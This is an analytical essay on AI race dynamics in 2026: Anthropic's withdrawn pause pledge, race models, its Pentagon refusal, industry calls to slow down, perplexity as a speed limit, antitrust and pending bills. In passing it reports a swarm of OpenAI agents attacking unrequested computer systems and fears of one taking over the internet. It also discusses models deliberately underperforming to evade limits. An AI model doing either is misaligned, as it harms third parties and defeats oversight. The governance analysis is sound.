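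No outsider could enforce any of this. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, as long as it published the change first. The second version soon widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Yet Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

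### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include the most demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed spies from stealing a model. Anthropic no longer commits to taking those measures alone, but it kept the safeguards it already had.

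The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, along with a "roadmap" of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. It may also justify going ahead with a dangerous model partly by pointing to the danger from competitors' models, a justification it had ruled out in 2023. If it does, it must compare its models with theirs and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report.

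An appendix contains what remains of the promise to delay:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs |
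| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps all three commitments. The standard for "highly capable" is demanding. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. The July text also says Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves the decision entirely to the company. Version 3.0 lacked this sentence, but Anthropic had made the point in an April revision and described it as a clarification.

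The second commitment is the kind of promise that works in an assurance game. But in the translation agencies' version of that game, North needed to be only two-thirds sure of South, while Anthropic asks for strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If Anthropic had five competitors and was 90% sure that each had strong safety measures, the chance that all five did would be 59%, assuming independence. Anthropic also concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

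### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic's argument for dropping the pledge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The total risk of catastrophe depends on all frontier developers.
2. If one of them pauses alone, the others carry on, and those with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research and to influence how things turn out.
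4. A lone pause may therefore make the world less safe.

The first premise is true, but how much it supports the conclusion depends on the kind of catastrophe. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one poorly protected model, so a pause by one company achieves little if equally capable models are available elsewhere. A pause can do more to reduce the risk of accidents. If three developers each had an independent 2% chance of losing control of an AI system, the chance of at least one such accident would be 5.9%. If one of them paused and the other two behaved as before, the chance would fall to 4.0%.

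The second premise assumes that the developer is at or near the front, since one that trails the others has no lead to give up. It also assumes that the others are less careful. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credits the original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. The more careful this made them, the less harm a pause by Anthropic would do. Every developer can also tell itself that it is the most careful. If three companies each refuse to pause for that reason, the race continues even though at least two of them are probably wrong.

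The other developers might also have slowed down if Anthropic had paused. Several of them supported calls for a joint slowdown in September 2026, so some might have joined a pause. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that a case of one developer pausing while others raced ahead had "not yet arisen", so both sides are guessing about how the others would respond.

The strength of the third premise depends on how long the pause lasts. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to keep serving its existing models during a pause while it worked on the missing safeguards. That seems feasible for a few months. A pause of several years would be much harder to survive, because customers would leave for better models and researchers would have only outdated ones to study. Anthropic had reason to expect a long pause. It cites a RAND report that found the highest level of security for AI models "currently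 not possible" without help from the national security community.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams are trying to build a very powerful AI system, and only the first to succeed matters. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system won't cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its skill minus *s*, and the fastest team wins.

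A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. With *n* teams, each then settles on a safety level of

*s* = μ/(*ne*)

or on 1 if the formula gives more than 1. If μ is 1 and hostility is 0.5, the results are these:

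| Number of teams | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 50% |

Adding teams makes each one more reckless because a team suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins. If a team cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Beating a fully safe rival is worth 0.5 to it, so it gains 0.005. In return, it accepts an extra 1% chance of disaster if it wins. With two teams, it wins half the time, so its expected loss is also 0.005 and it gains nothing overall. With three, it wins a third of the time, so its expected loss is only 0.0033 and it cuts safety. The teams stop cutting when their safety level reaches 0.67, where a rival's victory has become so dangerous that they value beating it less.

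Either halving the hostility or doubling μ would restore full safety, even with four teams. Doubling μ would do this because skill would decide the race more often and a small cut in safety would be less likely to change the winner.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that knowledge can add to the danger. If every team knows every team's skill, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by *e*. With skills of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the lead is 0.2 and the leader's safety level is 0.4. If the leader took more care, the runner-up would cut its own precautions and overtake it. Averaged over all possible skills, the winner's safety level among three teams is about 0.47, compared with 0.67 when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. This result concerns knowledge of rivals' skill, so it doesn't show that publishing safety measures, as Anthropic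 does in its Risk Reports, is harmful.

An extra team doesn't always reduce safety. If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses a safety level equal to that skill divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)*e*, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the hostility between them. At a hostility of 0.1, adding a third team raises the winner's average safety level from 0.61 to 0.63, because the best of three teams is usually more skilled than the best of two, and more skilled teams choose higher safety levels.

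The first commitment in Anthropic's appendix fits the model, in which a leader can use its lead to improve safety. But the model does not support Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. In the table, if one of three teams drops out, the chance of disaster falls from 33% to zero because the remaining two have less reason to hurry, an effect that Anthropic's argument leaves out. The model does not, however, account for differences in how much teams care about safety.

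Another invented example includes both effects. Three developers are equally likely to finish first. The careful one would run a 10% risk of disaster and the other two 40% each, so the overall risk is 30%. If the careful one drops out and the others don't change, the risk rises to 40%, as Anthropic fears. If the others respond by taking enough extra care to bring their own risk below 30%, the pause makes the world safer. With many close rivals, one departure would probably make little difference to how careful the others are. In the model, going from six teams to five raises the safety level only from 0.33 to 0.40.

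The model has other limits. It has a single finish line, but real developers release one model after another, and several of them can prosper at once. Teams choose their safety level only once, so they cannot reward or punish one another over time. The model leaves out governments. In it, precautions always slow teams down, although in practice some safety research also makes products more reliable and easier to sell. Nobody can measure *e* or μ for real companies, so the percentages only illustrate how the forces work.

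### Was the promise worthless?

A promise to hold back matters only when it is hard to keep, and critics of version 3.0 complain that Anthropic dropped its promise just as it was becoming hard to keep. The pressure was foreseeable, since Anthropic had warned of a race to the bottom in a 2023 footnote, and in 2026 it cited a similar race as its reason for withdrawing the pledge. People may have relied on the pledge when deciding to work at Anthropic or judging how urgently the industry needed laws, but the company could rewrite it.

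Williams and Freund report that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's commitments for this reason. They worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They also think an actual pause would have warned governments more credibly than a published report can.

Anthropic replies that the promise changed its behavior. To meet the requirements for level 3, it built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. It also says the policy helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic is judging its own influence, but the filters exist and other developers have adopted similar ones.

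Another defence is that the pledge depended on clear signs of danger, which never came. Anthropic's models began to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial was inconclusive. A strict pledge makes clear evidence less likely, because it gives a company a reason to avoid finding danger that would force it to stop.

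Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it as the best of three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it openly. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused. They reasonably defend the company's honesty in 2026, but they also concede much of what the critics say about the original promise.

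The pledge seems to have worked better on Anthropic's own staff than on its rivals. It gave staff a deadline, and they met it while the safeguards were not too burdensome. It did little to assure competitors that Anthropic would hold back, because breaking it carried no penalty beyond embarrassment. By contrast, a studio that breaks its union contract can face an arbitrator and a strike. Williams and Freund argue that if only outside rules can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for them than it has.

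### Refusing the Pentagon

On the day version 3.0 took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum over a different restraint, which Anthropic kept. The undisputed facts appear in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

The US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used a version of Claude since March 2025. In July 2025, it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn, it asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance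 AI makes possible. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block a forbidden use.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. In early March, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

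Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks. OpenAI accepted wording that allowed use for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement also reflected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is unclear how much of Anthropic's former work went to OpenAI rather than to other vendors.

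### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal court in California | Blocked the wider ban for the time being |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the department's designation |
| 27 August | Federal court in California | Found the wider measures and one designation unlawful |
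| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

In August, the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Under the ruling, the department could choose another supplier but could not impose sweeping penalties on a critic. The judge doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and were still discussing using its newer model, Mythos.

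The Washington court considered a separate designation under a 2018 law on procurement security. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority held the Pentagon had enough grounds to see Claude as a security risk in its systems. The military therefore can't use Claude, and contractors can't use it in their work for the Pentagon.

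On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of that court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) said in late November that they would probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

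### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon contract that Anthropic put at risk was worth at most about $100 million a year. In February 2026, the company put its annual revenue, projected from current sales, at $14 billion, so the contract was worth less than 1% of that revenue. By April, the projection had passed $30 billion. Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute, but it kept its market position after losing the Pentagon as a customer.

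The ban on contractors could have done far more damage, because many large companies do some work for the military and would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Claude. The California court blocked that ban within a month, so in April the Washington judges could describe what remained as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" (quoted by MeriTalk). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges still expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm.

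Losing a contract to a more accommodating supplier is what happens to a company that holds back in a multi-polar trap. The wider ban, however, was a punishment by a powerful customer rather than a result of competition, and Anthropic needed a court to survive it comfortably. A smaller developer with the same principles that relied on the government for most of its sales might have given in or gone out of business before any judge ruled.

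The refusal also may not have prevented the uses that Anthropic objected to, since the department could turn to other suppliers. It may have helped make such terms normal if OpenAI's limits hold, but otherwise it changed only which company's AI the military uses.

A pause in training would be a much harder test of whether a developer can hold back without being outcompeted. Anthropic lost one customer when it refused the Pentagon, but it could keep improving Claude for everyone else. During a pause, it could offer all its customers only an ageing model while its rivals released better ones.

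## The 2026 attempt by rival AI developers to slow down together

A developer that slows down has less to fear if its rivals slow down too. On 12 September 2026, less than seven months after Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause alone, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed outside inspectors, limits on the speed of progress, and talks with authoritarian governments. By that evening, leaders of three rival developers had publicly agreed with him, at least in outline.

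### Nine hours on a Saturday

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the sequence in US Eastern time:

- **10 a.m.:** Amodei published the essay.
- **11 a.m.:** Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right." He had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.
- **12.30 p.m.:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.
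- **7 p.m.:** Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through.

The industry was already under pressure. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning of AI's threat to humanity. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause by law, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

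A multi-polar trap requires rivals who would all prefer joint restraint, and four rival developers now said they did. But they risked little by saying so, and none of the three replies that Berkowitz quotes includes a speed or a date. A developer that is behind may also welcome a slowdown because it expects it to set the leader back most.

### What Amodei proposed

Puel (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had still considered a slowdown impossible, arguing that autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer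 systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

His plan has three steps, which the participants need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products.
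2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

Evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks, and considers them the key to verifying any promise about pace. In Dasdan's condition for lasting cooperation, they would raise ψ, the chance that a breach is detected.

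Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, much as Cold War treaties capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

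Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended) could greatly reduce the risk.

### How long a lead lasts

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals, chiefly China. If they slow down more than that, he expects those rivals to pull ahead and endanger national security.

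Suppose the leaders are *L* months ahead, meaning that their rivals would need *L* months to reach the leaders' present position. If the leaders then move at a fraction *r* of their rivals' speed, the gap shrinks by 1 − *r* months every month and closes after

*L*/(1 − *r*) months

With a lead of eight months, the results are these:

| Leaders' speed compared with rivals' | Lead gone after | Leaders' progress by then, in months at rivals' speed | Extra time gained |
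|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 months | 72 | 8 months |
| 75% | 32 months | 24 | 8 months |
| 50% | 16 months | 8 | 8 months |
| Full stop | 8 months | 0 | 8 months |

If a leading developer slows down alone, the extra time it gains for safety research always equals its lead. Slowing gently makes the slowdown last longer but doesn't add to that time. An eight-month lead therefore cannot provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants unless rivals slow down as well.

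The table assumes that the leaders would otherwise move at their rivals' speed. If they would instead move twice as fast, the 24 months of progress in the second row would take them only 12 months, so stretching it to 32 months would give them 20 extra months instead of eight. They could also slow to their rivals' speed and keep their whole lead indefinitely. The faster American developers are pulling away, the more they can slow down without being overtaken.

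Nobody knows how long the lead is. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* gives democracies a substantial lead in computing power but puts Chinese laboratories "not far behind" in model intelligence. If those laboratories learn partly by studying American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the lead would last longer than the table shows.

Governments can lengthen the lead too. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on advanced chips, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills on the subject that he supports. According to a November summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a new US rule also requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported, from unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot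 expects to take twice as long between major releases if it loses access to such computing power entirely. If controls halved the speed of all Chinese developers, American developers could halve theirs and stay just as far ahead. But trying to cripple China's AI industry may make it harder to persuade China to sign a treaty on the speed of AI development.

### Sacks's dare

David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among the prominent technology figures who objected that a slowdown would let adversaries without such scruples catch up. That Saturday, he also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was either an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suit the companies asking for them.

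His two points conflict, because by his own argument a developer that accepted the dare would be helping China. The dare is also a poor test of sincerity. In the translation agencies' prisoner's dilemma, North would vote for a rule that bound both agencies, but would still adopt AI if the vote failed. A company that wanted rules only to keep out competitors would do the same.

Mowshowitz summarises Amodei as arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot simply stop, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, and how a slightly better model would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. If a brief Chinese lead would do only limited harm, American developers could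 slow down for longer than the table allows.

Karpf (2026) raises a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed the slowdown. Slowing every developer equally would preserve their ranking, which benefits the leader. The proposal may still be right, but this is a good reason to let someone other than the leader set the limits.

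Amodei also believes that competition can sometimes reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and admits that it works best for a company in the lead and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz doubts that this trade-off is worthwhile, because rivals copy the speed along with the safety measures, and he considers even the best current measures badly inadequate. Candidates may also exaggerate how much they care about a practice to please a prospective employer.

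### What the developers did next

Anthropic carried out the first step within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The company was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team had six members, and that Anthropic could require them to leave some sensitive findings out of what they published. Altman had called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

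Puel calls Anthropic's measures modest but describes them as the first that a laboratory had committed to on its own. The company had already made a much more demanding commitment on its own in 2023, when it pledged to pause.

METR estimated in its first results, on 5 November, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that METR gave a range from 30% faster to three times as fast, and thought the company's use of AI in its own research was probably the main cause. The estimate is for October, only weeks after the essay, so it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic slowed down later.

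METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they rested on redacted evidence. But Kahn reports that METR could not assess how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR also could not publish Anthropic's own estimate of its progress on fundamental algorithms. A rival would want both facts to check whether Anthropic had slowed down.

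Dasdan's condition gives a rough idea of how much secrecy weakens cooperation. If evaluators notice 80% of breaches, cooperation survives as long as δ, the weight a company gives the next period, is at least 0.56. If they can tell outsiders about only half of the breaches they notice, δ must be at least 0.71. Both figures assume that a company gains as much from a breach as cooperation is worth to it per period, as with the translation agencies. Full publication might help rivals go faster, though.

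Embedded evaluators showed some independence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Meanwhile, developers kept releasing new models. Meta, which was not among the four developers in September, introduced its most capable models on 12 October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one scale, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the model scored a record 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it the following week. Developers probably did much of the work on these models before September, so some may have slowed down afterwards,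 but any slowdown had not yet affected customers.

Amodei rules out a halt in both of his essays. In the first, he writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in the second he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. In November, he wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following his proposed rules voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. The clearest delay OpenAI announced on 12 September was to its stock market listing, and delaying a listing does not by itself slow research.

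Anthropic went public on 19 November in an offering of about $81 billion, the largest on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By the end of the first day, investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The money could help Anthropic survive a slowdown that a poorer company might not. But its new shareholders bought shares expecting growth, and Altman had argued that OpenAI could do its safety work better as a private company.

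### Perplexity as a speedometer

Developers can't keep to a speed limit unless they agree on how to measure speed. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen (Pachocki, 2026). The proposal came two days after the news that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

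A model reads a passage piece by piece and assigns a probability to each piece before seeing it. If the probabilities it gave to the *n* pieces that actually came next are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity. They call it the pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

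Pachocki published pretraining loss figures for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and has fallen by about 14% a year since. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026), and OpenAI admits that its sample is small.

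Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit to stay within shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips.

Rivals could not check such a limit using the figures that companies publish today, partly because models split text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. Suppose two models give a 100-character passage the same overall probability, with a natural logarithm of −60. If one splits the passage into 20 tokens, its loss per token is 3 and its perplexity is about 20. If the other splits it into 30 tokens, its loss per token is 2 and its perplexity is about 7.4, although it predicted the passage no better. Dividing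 by characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, since both models would then have a loss of 0.6 per character.

The test text is a bigger obstacle, because each company tests its models on its own private data. When Anthropic replied on 4 December with a curve for its Claude models, outsiders could compare only the shapes of the two curves (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create one test for all the companies. The third party would have to keep the text secret, because the text might otherwise end up in the training data. It would also have to run the test inside each company, which embedded evaluators could do.

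A company might also make its model look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing that letter, yet the model could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that immediately but might miss a subtler version. Under a limit, examiners would have to worry about deliberate failure, which is much easier to arrange than the inflated results they normally worry about.

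Perplexity also doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Don't Worry About the Vase likewise finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. A limit fixed at GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would therefore have done little to restrain OpenAI for most of that time. Now that the loss is falling quickly again, a limit would have more effect.

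Writing for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, Kaplan (2026) welcomed shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But he warned that a limit on pretraining loss alone would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to invent better training methods. Larsen and colleagues share the second concern, because unused methods could accumulate and let a company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, leap ahead. They would therefore limit research on training methods too, though research is much harder to observe than a finished model. They still support Pachocki's limit as it stands, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, but Pachocki doesn't say who that would be.

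Publishing the figures could also lead developers to take fewer precautions. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that knew one another's skill took fewer precautions than teams that knew nobody's, and perplexity is much closer to a measure of skill than of safety. Kaplan replied in kind 12 days later, which is more encouraging because cooperation between rivals who deal with each other repeatedly often begins with small exchanges like this.

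### An agreement could be illegal

American competition law is generally hostile to agreements among rivals to limit what they produce, whatever their motives. On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Chatbot subscribers gain from a race between their suppliers, as the translation agencies' customers do, but unlike those customers they would also be among the victims if the race ended in a catastrophe.

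Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver or new legislation before working on safety. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* reports that in November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the Chamber opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

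Amodei and Altman may both be right, because they could have different conversations in mind. Two developers can compare ways to stop agents from attacking other people's computers while remaining free to build whatever they like. Each can also admit evaluators or publish its perplexity without asking anyone. A promise not to train a model above a certain level restricts the product itself, and is much more likely to need a waiver or a law. Amodei concedes in his essay that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging".

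Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones developers could adopt individually. That may be legally safer than a pact, but it makes each promise less useful, because in an assurance game a company wants to promise to hold back for as long as the others do. The more explicitly each promise depends on the others, the more it resembles the agreement that the subscribers allege. Hollywood studios avoid much of this problem by agreeing on their limits with a union. The only equivalent partner for AI developers is the government, which could impose the same limit on all of them, so they would not need an agreement with each other.

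### Governments as enforcers

By early December, the US government had obtained promises from the developers and from China, but none of these promises bound an American company to slow down.

President Trump and the developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators and to establish safety standards. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

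These deadlines make it easy to see which companies have kept their promise to have an auditor by December 31. They also apply to Meta and Nvidia, which did not take part in the September endorsements. But an auditor can only check whether a company follows the rules it has accepted, and the December commitments cover oversight, not the speed of AI development.

Amodei's second essay asks Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. He would let states pass stricter laws, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they had followed the federal rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress as of 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce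 Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in other respects:

| Proposal | Main difference | Could it limit the pace of progress? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Only by blocking dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Indirectly, by delaying releases |
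| SAFE AI Act | Places government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some unintended actions of their models | Yes, by limiting how fast capabilities grow |

None of them is law. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for, but it is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, which would be the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could become capable of taking over the internet within a year of his first essay.

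Under a rule about releases, a developer waiting for approval could also keep using its unreleased model to build the next one. This use of AI is what first persuaded Amodei that the industry had to slow down. Limits on growth would address it, but inspectors would have to monitor work inside the companies, and METR has already found how much a developer wants to keep secret there.

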